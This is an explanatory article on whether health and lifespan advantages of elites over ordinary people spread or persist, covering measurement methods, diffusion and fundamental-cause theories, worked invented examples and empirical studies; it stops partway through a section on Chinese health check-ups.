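# Do Health and Lifespan Gaps Between Elites and Commoners Persist or Spread Away?

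## How gaps in length of life are measured

Health inequality is the difference in sickness and length of life between the better-off and worse-off members of a society. For two centuries or more, new medical knowledge has often reached the rich and powerful first, and researchers disagree about what follows. Some think the advantage spreads, so that ordinary people come to live as long as the elite once did. Others think new gaps open as old ones close, because money and knowledge help protect people from the main causes of death at the time. A third view is that treatments that slow ageing, or raise human capacities above the normal healthy level, could break the historical pattern and create a lasting biological elite, whose social advantage rests on bodies or minds that others cannot obtain.

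The answer depends heavily on how researchers measure the gap. The same deaths can show an elite advantage or none, depending on the age from which researchers start counting. An advantage can also shrink or grow depending on whether they calculate it as a difference or a ratio.

### Who the elites and the commoners are

In historical studies, an elite is a group that stood out by rank, office or income and whose births and deaths were recorded. David, Johansson and Pozzi (2010), in *The Demography of an Early Mortality Transition*, studied a very narrow elite of English kings and queens and the legitimate children of the royal house, about a hundred people over three centuries. Kendall, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Health inequality in Britain before 1750*, studied the ducal class, the legitimate offspring of kings, queens, dukes and duchesses. Rahal, Reeves and Tropf, in *The Legacy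 of Longevity*, define their elite by descent from the British aristocracy and cover 1500 to 2016. Many countries have no aristocracy, and where one exists, its wealth and power have changed a great deal. Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues (2022), in *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run*, therefore used members of national parliaments in 11 countries. Studies of recent decades more often rank people by income or education.

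"Commoner" is a looser term that usually means the whole population, elite included. This distorts the comparison little when the elite is a percent or two of the total. For the centuries before national statistics, researchers have to reconstruct the histories of ordinary families from parish registers. Johansson (2010), in *Medics, Monarchs and Mortality, 1600-1800*, compared royals based in London with families in rural villages, where exposure to infection could be much lower, so part of any difference reflects place rather than rank. Income studies often compare the top with the bottom and leave out the middle. The gap between the richest and poorest 5 percent will normally be wider than the gap between the richest 5 percent and the average, so the two should not be treated as the same measure.

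### Life expectancy and death rates

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live at a given set of death rates. Demographers calculate it from a life table, which lists the chance at each age of dying before the next birthday. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) distinguishes two kinds of table in *Period and cohort life expectancy explained* (2023). A period table applies the death rates of a single year, or a few years, to an imaginary lifetime. A cohort table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates they experienced at each age, with projections for ages they have not yet reached.

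When death rates are falling, cohort life expectancy is higher than period life expectancy, by around 8 to 10 years in England and Wales for people born between 1950 and 2000. Genealogies of royals yield cohort figures, while official statistics for past years are mostly period figures. In such periods, part of the gap between the two is therefore an artefact of the different measures.

Deaths in early childhood strongly affect both versions. The table below gives invented ages at death for 1,000 commoners and 1,000 members of an elite, in a society where many children die young.

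| Age at death | Average age at death in this band | Commoners | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1 | 250 | 350 |
| 5 to 24 | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| 25 to 64 | 45 | 400 | 250 |
| 65 and over | 75 | 250 | 350 |
| **Life expectancy at birth** | | **38.5 years** | **38.6 years** |
| **Remaining life expectancy at 5** | | **46.0 years** | **53.8 years** |
| **Remaining life expectancy at 25** | | **31.5 years** | **37.5 years** |

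Life expectancy at birth is the sum of all the ages at death divided by 1,000, and the groups are level on that measure. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of further years lived by people who reach a given age. The elite leads by almost eight years at age five and by six at 25. Its hundred extra deaths in early childhood cancel its whole advantage later in life. Kendall and colleagues report a similar pattern among English dukes before 1750, whose under-fives died at least as often as other children and whose older children died less often.

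Studies of people who join an elite as adults have to start later. Clarke and colleagues measured remaining life expectancy from 45, roughly the average age at which their politicians entered parliament. They also used the standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which is the number of deaths in a group divided by the number expected if its members died at the general population's rates for the same age, sex and year. Suppose a parliament of 600 would lose 12 members in a year at those rates but loses 9. Its SMR is 9 divided by 12, or 0.75. An SMR of 1 means no difference, and an SMR below 1 means the elite has lower mortality. Without the adjustment for age, members of parliament would look unhealthy because they are older than the average citizen.

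An SMR is a ratio, so Clarke and colleagues fitted a Gompertz model to estimate years of life. The model assumes that the risk of dying rises by a constant percentage with each year of age, which allows a rough conversion from SMRs to years. If the risk doubles every eight years, which is close to the usual figure for adults, a group with an SMR of 0.5 at every age has the same risk as ordinary people eight years younger. Its members can expect to live a little less than eight years longer than ordinary people of the same age. An SMR of 0.8 corresponds to an age difference of about two and a half years.

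### Gap, ratio and lag

People often use "gap" for three different quantities. The gap itself is the difference, in years of life, between the life expectancy of an elite and that of the general population at one date. The ratio compares their death rates. The lag is the number of calendar years the general population takes to reach a level the elite has already reached. Canudas-Romo and Schoen use "gap" and "lag" in the same way in *Age-specific contributions to changes in the period and cohort life expectancy*, but to compare period and cohort figures.

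The gap in life expectancy between elites and commoners can shrink while the ratio of their child death rates grows. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 commoner children and 200 of every 1,000 elite children die before the age of five, at an average age of one, and that survivors in both groups live to 60 on average. The ratio of child death rates is 1.5, and the gap in life expectancy at birth is 5.9 years. If the death rates fall to 10 and 4 per 1,000 a century later and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 2.5 while the gap falls to about four months.

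In real populations, the difference in death rates can also fall while the ratio rises. *Changes in mortality inequalities over two decades* (Mackenbach, Kulhánová and colleagues, 2016) compared European adults with low and high education in the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Among Swiss men, the difference fell from 688 to 557 deaths per 100,000 a year, while the ratio rose from 1.86 to 2.10. Among Swedish men, the difference fell from 445 to 412 and the ratio rose from 1.60 to 1.78.

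The Swiss figures imply that the death rate of less educated men fell from about 1,490 to 1,060, and that of highly educated men from about 800 to 510. The fall was larger in absolute terms among the less educated, but smaller as a percentage (29 percent against 37). When both rates are falling, the absolute difference between them narrows as long as the elite's percentage decline divided by the commoners' is smaller than the starting ratio of the commoners' death rate to the elite's. In the Swiss case, the declines have a ratio of about 1.3, and the starting ratio was 1.86.

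The overall death rate also limits how large either measure can get. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, a comparison of maternal and child health across countries, found that small ratios are almost inevitable where mortality is high, and small differences are almost inevitable where it is very low. A modest ratio in the seventeenth century and a large one today are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that privilege has come to matter more. The same paper found countries that kept ratios low as mortality fell, so ratios tend to rise when mortality falls but do not have to.

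A gap can also be expressed as a lag, the number of years since a leading group had the life expectancy that the trailing group has now. In *Falling behind*, Kulkarni, Levin-Rector and colleagues (2011) averaged life expectancy each year across the ten countries with the lowest mortality, then found the year when that average matched US life expectancy in 2007. American men and women were both 3.2 years below the 2007 average, which put men 13 calendar years behind and women 16. The lag is roughly the gap divided by the yearly gain in the leading countries, which had been about a quarter of a year for men and a fifth for women.

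A lag in calendar years is easy to confuse with a difference in years of life. Kirkendoll, in *Where you live still affects how long you live*, reports that the United States was 29 years behind the best-performing countries in 1970 in preventing deaths before 70, and that by 2019 "that gap had grown to 38 years." Both figures are lags in calendar years and don't mean that Americans lose that many years of life.

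The distinction between the lag and the gap matters most when both groups are improving. Suppose that in 1900 life expectancy is 60 for an elite and 52 for the general population, and that each gains a fifth of a year annually. The population reaches 60 in 1940, but by then the elite has reached 68. As long as the trend lasts, the population reaches each level 40 years after the elite, and the gap stays at eight years. One could correctly conclude from the lag that the advantage spread, or from the gap that it persisted.

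### Selected elites and missing children

Elite groups are small, so a few deaths, or a decision about whom to include, can change the average a lot. David and colleagues had data on 49 males and 52 females. They put life expectancy at birth for sixteenth-century English royals at 24.8 years, whereas an earlier researcher who included the Scottish royal family, whose members died much younger, estimated 15.2.

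Joining an elite can also depend on surviving long enough to qualify. Politicians must live long enough to win an election, so comparing their average age at death with that of the whole population, which includes people who died at 10 or 20, would overstate the benefit of holding office. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. A well-known example involves Oscar winners. *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses* restates the original finding that winners lived 3.9 years longer than co-stars who never won, 79.7 years against 75.8. According to *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a reanalysis found no significant difference after accounting for the fact that winners had to survive until they won. The original team has since revisited the question with longer follow-up and still lists the bias among the uncertainties.

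The usual remedy is to count years of life only from the point when a person joins the elite. Clarke and colleagues counted each politician's years from first election and compared them with people of the same age and sex who were alive in the same year. This removes the earlier years, in which a future politician could not have died, though some selection probably remains. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* (Yang, Burgess and Schooling, 2025) uses the example of Nobel Prize winners to show that dropping the years before the prize does not fully solve the problem, because scientists who live long enough to receive one differ from those who die first. Similarly, someone who is seriously ill at 44 is less likely to run for parliament. Defining the top group by income has a related weakness, since sickness lowers earnings and so moves people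 out of that group before they die.

This problem mostly doesn't affect hereditary elites, which is one reason they remain useful to study despite their small numbers. The exception is people who marry in, such as some of the women in the royal data, because they had to survive childhood before they could join the family.

The other persistent problem is that early records omit many dead children. The royal genealogy is unusually complete and lists even stillbirths, but the ducal records miss some deaths under the age of ten, as David and colleagues point out. Parish registers are also incomplete, because researchers can follow only the families that did not move away. If the elite's records in the invented table left out 100 of its 350 early deaths, the remaining 900 lives would average 42.8 years, and an elite that was level with the commoners at birth would appear to lead by more than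 four years. The same omission from the commoners' records would make the elite look worse off than it was. Remaining life expectancy at five would not change in either case, so for early periods a difference among older children or adults is safer evidence than a difference at birth.

### What would count as diffusion or persistence

Diffusion is the spread of a treatment, practice or piece of knowledge from its first users to the rest of a population. A single treatment has diffused when most of the people who could benefit from it receive it, and the lag is the time that took. For length of life, there is a weak test and a strong test. The weak test is whether the general population reaches a level the elite reached earlier. Any society with steadily falling mortality will eventually pass this test. The strong test also requires the gap in years to narrow towards zero, for adults as well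 as at birth.

Persistence means that the gap in adult remaining life expectancy does not narrow over several generations, even if commoners keep reaching the elite's former levels. If new gaps replace old ones, individual treatments should spread and differences in deaths from particular diseases should close, while the total gap stays open. If the elite were permanent, the general population would never reach the elite's level, and the time lag behind that level would grow by a year every year.

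In the remaining, mixed case, the gap shrinks but the ratio grows. Mackenbach and colleagues regard this as a real but incomplete improvement. They reason that people's lives are affected by the number of excess deaths, and that doubling a rare risk adds few deaths. By that reasoning, the mixed case counts as partial diffusion. The ratio is still useful because it shows whether the elite is better at avoiding the deaths that remain.

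## The view that elite advantages spread to everyone

The most optimistic view of elite health is that the rich only get new treatments earlier. They buy them while they are still expensive and uncertain, and everyone else later gets cheaper and better versions. If this is right, a gap in life expectancy mostly reflects useful advances that have not yet reached everyone, and it will close as they spread.

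In Johansson's history of British life expectancy, kings and their relatives began to outlive other people, and ordinary families followed after a delay during which inequality temporarily grew. Johansson also cites the French demographer Jean-Claude Chesnais, who argued in 1992 that new habits start "within privileged milieux" and gradually reach ordinary people. Chesnais explained differences between countries similarly, arguing that the richest would always be the first to afford new ways of controlling disease. He dated the first real medical revolution to the germ theory of the late nineteenth century, whereas Johansson thinks useful knowledge was already growing and reaching wealthy patients from the sixteenth century.

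Johansson and Chesnais both explain longer lives mainly by knowledge, and much of the optimism that gains will spread depends on this explanation. A doctor who learns how to prevent scurvy can use that knowledge on any number of patients, whereas food that one family eats is not available to another. Johansson's main evidence is that the first people to live longer were already rich and well fed, so something other than hunger must have been killing them.

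In *Great Escape*, a talk about his book *The Great Escape*, the economist Angus Deaton compares progress to prisoners of war tunnelling out of a camp. The escape creates inequality between those who get away and those who stay behind, but it doesn't make the world worse. ThinkProgress' *Why The World Is So Unequal*, a summary of the book, describes waves of inequality and catch-up, in which the best-off test new ideas before the rest of society applies them. In *What does the empirical evidence tell us about the injustice of health*, Deaton (2011) also judged that health inequalities caused by medical innovation are among the most benign. The prison camp comparison is imperfect because an escaped prisoner does little for those left inside, while the head-start argument depends on the first people to benefit making it easier for others to follow.

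### How the head start ends

The argument starts from the cost and risk of new treatments. A treatment usually has a large one-off development cost and a much smaller cost per patient. Suppose development costs £100 million and each course costs £1,000 to make. The price has to be £101,000 to cover both if there are 1,000 buyers, but only £1,100 if there are a million. The treatment may be developed only because rich people are willing to pay the higher price, and these early buyers also take the risk of finding out whether it works.

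The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made this case in a draft answer to whether new technologies would benefit only the rich and powerful. The finished answer is in his FAQ on transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. He writes that experimental procedures usually go only to "research subjects and the very rich", and that costs fall as the procedures become routine. He presents this as a typical pattern but doesn't measure it. Research subjects and the very rich are also different people. Volunteers in clinical trials often bear the risk, and taxpayers often fund the research, so the elite may contribute less than the argument implies. Where they do, their early access is harder to justify as a reward for going first, but the treatment can still spread.

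Costs then fall with practice as well as scale. In manufacturing, the cost of each unit often drops by a roughly constant percentage every time total output doubles. At 20 percent per doubling, a thousandfold increase in output cuts the unit cost to about a tenth. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects markets in rich countries to lower the cost of radical life extension and drugs that improve thinking. His example is mobile phones, which began as a technology for the rich, then improved so quickly that buying a luxury model stopped giving any advantage.

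Whether life extension becomes cheap depends much on the kind of treatment. A pill can be mass-produced, so its price is likely to fall as the price of phones did, but a procedure that takes many hours of a specialist's time is likely to stay expensive. In *Intimations of Immortality*, the philosopher John Harris (2002) expected life extension to stay expensive, because people already alive would probably need repeated interventions and changes to embryos would probably require reproductive technology.

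Another assumption is that an elite can't keep medical knowledge to itself for long. The elite's doctors have other patients, students and rivals, and researchers make their reputations by publishing. A patent delays copying, but its owner has to disclose the invention, and the protection eventually expires. Applying the knowledge is usually harder than getting it. Johansson describes much of what Europeans learned between 1550 and 1750 as useful but expensive to implement, and even middling families in towns could not afford many of the measures that doctors prescribed.

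Some people still can't pay after the price has fallen, so the argument also depends on governments providing access. Amodei expects citizens of rich democracies to demand access to anything that improves life so much, and expects their governments to be capable of providing it, though he adds that the outcome isn't predetermined. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Human Genetic Enhancements* that a subsidy can benefit the taxpayers who fund it, because healthier people are less likely to infect others and may contribute more and use less publicly funded care. Reducing infection was a strong reason to subsidise protection against smallpox, but it will be a weak reason to subsidise treatments for ageing, which isn't contagious.

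By Deaton's own account, this step fails where states lack the capacity to deliver treatment. Children in poor countries still die of common illnesses that doctors have known how to treat for almost a century, even though the knowledge is public and many of the treatments are cheap. This kind of spread depends on institutions, which a country may not develop for a very long time.

### Rogers's adoption curve

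The American sociologist Everett Rogers gave the standard description of how new things spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Few people adopt an innovation at first, because it is unproven and most people know nobody who uses it. Uptake speeds up as users pass on their experience, then slows when few non-users remain. The share of people who have adopted the innovation follows an S-shaped curve over time. Rogers called the first 2.5 percent of adopters "innovators" and the last 16 percent "laggards", and found that earlier adopters tended to have more education and higher social status.

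The logistic equation produces a curve with this shape. Each year the share of users grows by *r* × share × (1 − share), where *r* is the growth rate. With *r* at 0.4, the number of users grows by about half each year at first, and the share goes from 10 to 90 percent in 11 years. The table gives an invented example in which elites and commoners both follow this curve, with commoners 10 years behind. Year 0 is when half of the elite has adopted the treatment.

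| Year | Elite using it | Commoners using it | Adoption gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 76 |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| 15 | 99.8% | 88% | 12 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2 |

The gap peaks at about 76 points in year 5 and falls to about 2 points in year 20. Someone who surveyed both groups only in year 5 would find the treatment almost universal among the elite and rare among commoners, and might reasonably conclude that the elite had kept it for themselves.

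The peak gap depends on the growth rate multiplied by the lag. Halving the lag to five years lowers the peak to 46 points. If both groups adopt twice as fast and the lag stays at 10 years, the peak rises to 96 points, but the gap closes sooner afterward. A very wide gap can therefore be a sign of fast adoption.

The example assumes that use of the treatment rises toward 100 percent in both groups, with a fixed lag between them. These assumptions guarantee that the gap closes, so the example doesn't show that gaps close in reality. It also covers only one treatment, whereas life expectancy depends on many.

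### The case against levelling down

Levelling down means making people more equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Most defenders of life extension reject levelling down, such as banning a treatment until everyone can have it. Harris imagines twins with cancer, only one of whom doctors can cure. Nobody would refuse to treat the curable twin out of fairness to the other. Hospitals also give some patients kidney transplants even though there are too few kidneys for all.

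Harris also doubts that anyone could ban life extension separately from ordinary medicine. Treatments that prevented heart disease, cancer and dementia would also lengthen life, so a ban would mean letting people get diseases that doctors knew how to prevent. Bostrom adds that genetic treatments may first help people born with the worst genes, because correcting a serious defect in a single gene may well be easier than improving a healthy set of genes. If so, early progress would narrow inequality in health.

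None of this requires the treatment to spread. Harris opposed a ban even though he expected "parallel populations" of mortals and near-immortals living in the same country. In The Conversation's *Want to live longer*, the philosopher John K. Davis links the case against a ban to the head-start argument, pointing out that television sets were once a toy for the wealthy and are now in poor households too. If life extension followed the same course, a ban would also harm the people it was meant to protect, by delaying when they could afford it.

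Opponents of a ban can still demand a lot from governments. Harris wants "strenuous and realistic efforts" to distribute the benefits justly, and Davis thinks society must subsidise access as far as it can afford to. Bostrom prefers progressive taxation and publicly funded services to prohibition. Michal Masny goes further and argues that justice favours developing treatments for ageing and giving them to everyone unconditionally, because many people now lack sufficient opportunity to live a complete life.

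The twin and kidney cases are persuasive partly because curing one patient doesn't affect the other. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. In a passage from his book in The Incidental Economist's *Quote*, Deaton accepts the appeal of this test but warns that it fails if only money counts as a loss, since people can also lose things such as political influence. He doesn't think that healthy people undermine the health of others, but he worries that the very rich use their wealth to bend politics in their favour. Life extension could link health to political power, since, as Davis acknowledges, people who lived for decades or centuries longer would have more time to consolidate their advantages.

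Davis also describes a subtler harm, which is that dying at 80 may be a greater loss if a treatment could have given you another hundred years. He suggests multiplying the extra years by the chance of getting them, so a 20 percent chance of a hundred years would make death worse by 20 years. He doesn't think this harm justifies a ban, and it is hard to see how it could, since expensive new treatments of every kind cause it to some degree. The worry about power is more serious and is a reason to limit what wealth can buy in politics. It would justify withholding a treatment only if such limits had failed and the advantage was going to last.

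### People who die during the wait

The main objection to the head-start argument is that people who die before a treatment reaches them never benefit from its spread. In the example, commoners reach any given level of use 10 years after the elite. Suppose there are a million commoners, the disease kills one in every 1,000 of those untreated each year, and the treatment always works. The lag then causes 10,000 more deaths than if commoners had adopted the treatment on the elite's schedule, however steep the adoption curves are. Once adoption is complete, the gap in use is zero and doesn't reflect those deaths.

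The delay before an advantage spreads can also last for generations. Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, says that the medical knowledge that first lengthened the lives of kings and dukes took almost two hundred years to noticeably affect the health of the population. An advantage that eventually spreads is little comfort to people who die before it reaches them. Even a short delay in access to treatments for ageing would matter a great deal to the old, because most people who are now 85 will not live another ten years.

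A defender can reply that without early buyers, commoners might have waited even longer. That is a good argument against a proposed ban if early buyers speed up development, but it doesn't excuse a lag that a government could have shortened by paying for the treatment sooner. The objection therefore doesn't challenge the prediction that advantages eventually spread, but it makes the length of the lag as important as whether the gap closes.

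### What the view predicts

If elite advantages are head starts, treatments should eventually reach people of every rank, and prices should fall substantially along the way. The delay should be shorter for treatments that are easy to make and deliver, and where governments are willing and able to supply them. Amodei forecasts that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

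Testing this requires records that continue well after the elite has finished adopting a treatment, because delay and exclusion look alike at first. If 30 percent of the commoners in the example could never get the treatment, the gap in year 5 would be 80 points instead of 76, a difference few surveys could detect. By year 20, the gap would be 31 points instead of 2.

The view predicts that the lifespan gap will widen when useful knowledge is new and then narrow towards zero, which is the strong test of diffusion. Johansson notes that even the poorest Europeans now outlive the kings and princes of earlier periods, but that high-income Europeans still live substantially longer than low-income ones. Continuing innovation could keep the gap open by giving the elite new advantages.

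Wohns and Promislow (2025), in *Lessons for Responsible Geroscience From the History of Longevity*, point out that sanitation, mass vaccination and similar measures lengthened lives by protecting whole communities, whereas the treatments for ageing now in trials are for individuals. When they wrote, none of these treatments had been proven to slow ageing in humans. A sewer protects everyone in the street at once, so its success is weak evidence that something people buy one at a time will spread. Drugs and other treatments that doctors gave to individual patients provide more relevant evidence.

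## The view that new gaps replace old ones

A treatment can reach everyone without closing the lifespan gap, because by then the elite may have newer treatments that others lack. The best-known version of this argument is fundamental cause theory, which holds that money, knowledge, power and connections protect health whichever diseases are common at the time, so inequality persists even after any single cause of it is removed.

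In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995), Link and Phelan developed the theory partly to explain why an earlier prediction had failed. In 1964 Charles Kadushin declared that lower-class Americans were no more likely to become ill than anyone else. He expected better sanitation and mass immunisation to make exposure to disease "more and more equal for all social classes". This was reasonable, because bad housing and dirty water had caused much of the excess sickness among the poor, and both were becoming rarer. But the gradient, in which death rates fall step by step as income, education or class rises, persisted. By the 1990s researchers were attributing it to smoking, diet and exercise, although there was no evidence before the 1960s that poorer people smoked more.

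*Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) reports that among American men aged 25 to 64 in 2005, 821 in every 100,000 with less than 12 years of education died that year, compared with 249 in every 100,000 with more than 12 years.

### Resources that work against any disease

Money and knowledge help against almost every disease, while a vaccine protects against only one. During a cholera epidemic, a rich person can leave the area. If the main danger is heart disease, the same person can eat better and find a good cardiologist. Phelan and colleagues call such advantages flexible resources. Some of them protect people even without any effort on their part. Someone who buys a house in a wealthy neighbourhood also gets cleaner air, less crime and better clinics nearby, whether or not health was a reason for moving there.

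Smoking is a well-documented case. Link used opinion polls to trace what Americans believed after scientists tied cigarettes to lung cancer in the early 1950s. In 1954 most people had heard of the findings, but only a minority believed them. Belief did not depend on education, and smoking depended on it only a little. Over the next 45 years, educated people became much more likely to accept the link, less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. The discovery eventually saved many lives in every class, but it also created an education gradient in smoking that had hardly existed before.

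Link and Phelan say that the theory applies only while diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments keep changing. Without new diseases or discoveries, each advance would eventually reach everyone and the gradient would disappear. People who think that elite advantages are head starts agree with this, but the two sides disagree about whether the elite ever stops getting new ones.

### The stages a disease passes through

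*A Social History of Disease* (Clouston and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory by dividing the history of a disease into four stages. At first nobody knows how to prevent or treat the disease, so privilege offers little protection. Then knowledge appears and spreads unevenly, which creates inequality. Later the knowledge reaches most people and inequality shrinks. Finally the disease becomes rare or disappears. In summarising this account, *When Did the Health Gradient Emerge?* (Bengtsson, Dribe and Helgertz, 2020) adds that early differences may even favour people of lower status, and that death rates eventually fall faster among them than among the elite.

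Diseases differ a lot in how long the unequal stage lasts. Before there was a vaccine, polio struck people of every rank, including President Franklin Roosevelt. Richer Americans were more likely to get the vaccine at first, but the government soon approved it for wide distribution, and the inequality was brief. The Pap test, which detects early signs of cervical cancer, dates from the 1940s, yet Phelan and colleagues still found prominent inequality in its use in 2010. One likely reason is that women need screening throughout adult life, whereas a course of vaccine is short.

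The effect of a new treatment on the gap also depends on who has the disease when the treatment arrives. Suppose a disease kills 40 in every 1,000 people in both groups, and a perfect cure reaches 90 percent of the elite and half of commoners. Deaths fall to 4 per 1,000 among the elite and 20 among commoners, so the cure creates a difference of 16. If the disease had been killing only 10 per 1,000 of the elite but still 40 per 1,000 commoners, the same cure with the same access would leave 1 death per 1,000 among the elite and 20 among commoners, and the difference would fall from 30 to 19. Phelan and colleagues call this a "give back effect". Even an unequally distributed treatment can narrow the gap if the disease mostly affects the poor. The ratio of commoner to elite deaths still rises in this example, from 4 to 20.

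In 2000 the Brazilian epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues described a similar sequence for public health programmes, drawing on studies of child health in Brazil. Their inverse equity hypothesis holds that new programmes reach richer families first, so inequality in coverage, sickness and death grows. It shrinks only after rich families have reached the lowest rates achievable at the time and poor families begin to catch up. Because child deaths can't fall below zero, the rich eventually can't improve much further, which lets the poor catch up. Adult lifespan has no agreed ceiling, so an elite could keep pulling ahead for much longer.

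### How every gap can close while the total stays open

The table below uses an invented example to show how many years of life expectancy commoners lose, relative to the elite, to each of three diseases. Between years 0 and 40, the elite learns to avoid disease B while commoners learn to avoid disease A. Forty years later, commoners learn to avoid disease B while the elite learns to avoid disease C.

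| Year | Gap from disease A | Gap from disease B | Gap from disease C | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 0 | 0 | 4 years |
| 20 | 2 years | 2 years | 0 | 4 years |
| 40 | 0 | 4 years | 0 | 4 years |
| 60 | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 4 years | 4 years |

A historian of disease A would correctly report that the elite's advantage spread to everyone within 40 years, and a historian of disease B would later report the same, yet the total gap has not changed. So case histories of single treatments can't show that inequality in lifespan is falling, even if many of them end with the treatment reaching everyone.

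If elite life expectancy rises by *g* years per calendar year and commoners lag *L* calendar years behind, the total gap is *g* × *L* years, because that is how much the elite has gained since it had the life expectancy commoners have now. In the table, elite life expectancy rises by four years every 40 years, or 0.1 a year, and commoners are 40 years behind, so the gap is 0.1 × 40, or 4 years.

Under this rule, the gap can widen even as treatments spread faster, if progress also speeds up. If elite life expectancy rises by 0.2 years annually and the lag is 30 years, the gap is 6 years. If the elite then gains 0.6 years annually and the lag falls to 15 years, the gap settles at 9 years. Because progress has tripled, the gap would shrink only if the lag fell below 10 years, a third of its old length. Commoners are still better off with faster progress, since their own life expectancy also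 rises by 0.6 years annually. AI might change both the rate of progress and the lag, and its effect on the gap would depend on which changed by the larger factor.

### When the rule breaks down

The formula assumes steady progress, but in general the gap equals whatever the elite gained over the last *L* years. If progress stopped, a 6-year gap would shrink by 0.2 years annually and vanish after 30 years, a numerical example of Link and Phelan's condition. If progress suddenly tripled and the lag stayed at 30 years, the gap would take 30 years to widen from 6 to 18 years. A gap measured soon after a breakthrough can therefore be far from its eventual size.

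A shortening lag can also make a lasting gap look temporary. Suppose elite lifespans rise by 0.2 years annually and the lag shortens by half a year every year. Commoners' lifespans then rise by 0.3 years annually, 0.2 from following the elite and 0.1 from the shortening lag. Someone who studied only this period might conclude that the gap would close, but if the lag stopped shortening at 15 years, the gap would stop shrinking at 3 years.

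The other assumption is that commoners follow the same path as the elite, only later. *Cause-specific inequalities in mortality in Scotland* challenges this by comparing death rates in 1980–82 and 2000–02. Between those periods, deaths from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart, fell by 73 percent in the least deprived areas and by 36 percent in the most deprived. These figures alone don't rule out a lag, because the fall may have started later in poor areas. Suicide, drugs, alcohol and assault became more important causes of death in the most deprived neighbourhoods as older causes declined, which is stronger evidence against the assumption. People who die of causes that never became common among the elite are not following the elite's path. In that case the gap can exceed *g* × *L* and may not close with time.

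### Tests on diseases that became preventable

If privilege protects people by helping them use medical knowledge, it should do little against diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. Phelan and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which two doctors trained in epidemiology rated causes of death by how preventable they were. Inequality was significantly greater for highly preventable causes, such as lung cancer and ischaemic heart disease, than for less preventable ones, such as brain cancer. This is also evidence against the view that most of the gradient exists because sickness makes people poor, since brain cancer should then have a steep gradient too.

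Chang and Lauderdale (2009) used national surveys of American adults from 1976 to 2004 to compare cholesterol levels before and after the spread of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. At the start, people with higher incomes had higher cholesterol, probably because they could afford more fatty food. By the time statins were in wide use, people with higher incomes had lower cholesterol than those with lower incomes.

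The reversal is good evidence for the theory because the rich began at a disadvantage, so the later gradient can't be left over from an earlier one. It is weaker evidence about statins, because diets and exercise habits also changed between the 1970s and 2004, and comparing two periods can't fully separate their effects from those of the drugs. Cholesterol is only a risk factor, and the surveys end too early to show whether the gradient faded as statins became cheaper.

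A single drug could be an unusual case, so Glied and Lleras-Muney (2008) compared many diseases, using American death records and, separately, a cancer registry. They measured medical progress by how fast deaths from each disease had fallen and by how many active drug ingredients regulators had approved to treat it. On both measures, differences by education grew more for diseases with more progress. The drug count is the more convincing measure because deaths can fall without medical progress. If educated people had begun to avoid a disease for some unrelated reason, deaths from it would have fallen and differences by education would have grown.

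Adopting new treatments first can also harm privileged groups. Many American women took hormone replacement therapy for the menopause until a major study, the Women's Health Initiative, linked it to breast cancer. Over the next two years, new cases of breast cancer fell sharply among white women aged 50 and over, who had been more likely to take the hormones, but stayed fairly steady among black women. A later analysis found that the fall was limited to white women in high-income counties. Privileged women had been early users of a treatment that raised their risk, and they benefited most when doctors discovered the danger. This doesn't show that they reacted faster than others, since more of them had been taking hormones in the first place.

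Research on new technology more often measures access than health. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health* (Weiss, Rydland and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 33 studies on topics from brain surgery to online patient records. Most measured who obtained or used a technology, and only some tracked its effects on sickness or death. A gap in access will have little effect on length of life if the technology does little for health.

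### Monks who share living conditions

Fundamental cause theory also implies that rank should stop mattering where people of different rank have the same resources. Monasteries come close to this. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024) studied 2,421 German monks born between 1840 and 1959. Padres had university degrees in theology and often led the monastery, while brothers usually had less education and worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Both groups had the same housing, similar food and equal access to medical care, and neither had to worry about money.

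The researchers followed the monks from age 30 and compared survival in six groups by year of birth. They found no statistically significant difference between padres and brothers in any group. Among the 890 monks born between 1900 and 1919, the average age at death was 74.1 for padres and 75.1 for brothers. In the earliest group, born between 1840 and 1859, padres lived 6.5 years longer on average, but the group had only 58 members, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

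The early groups are also weak evidence because there may have been little inequality outside the monastery for communal life to remove. Bengtsson and colleagues found that a consistent class gradient in adult mortality emerged among men in southern Sweden only after 1970, and Germany may have been similar. The monks born after 1900 are a better test, because many lived into a period when education made a clear difference to other men's mortality.

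Monks are also an unusual group. Monasteries turned away applicants with serious illnesses, and the brothers did none of the dangerous work that shortens many poorer men's lives. But an earlier comparison covering 1984 to 1998 suggests that monastic life helped the brothers rather than harming the padres. Less educated monks lived longer than less educated men outside, while highly educated monks lived about as long as their counterparts. It isn't clear from the data whether housing, work, habits or companionship was responsible. Inequality in mortality persisted in Britain after the National Health Service made medical care available to everyone, so equal care is probably only part of the explanation.

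### First health check-ups in China

*The line is drawn, the fate is cast* (Chen, Bracke and Delaruelle, 2026) tests the stages in China by studying the household registration system, or *hukou*, which classifies people as urban or rural and affects their access to jobs, insurance and welfare. The study used a 2014 survey in which people aged 45 and over recalled when they first had each of six check-ups. The samples ranged from about 8,900 to 18,000 people.

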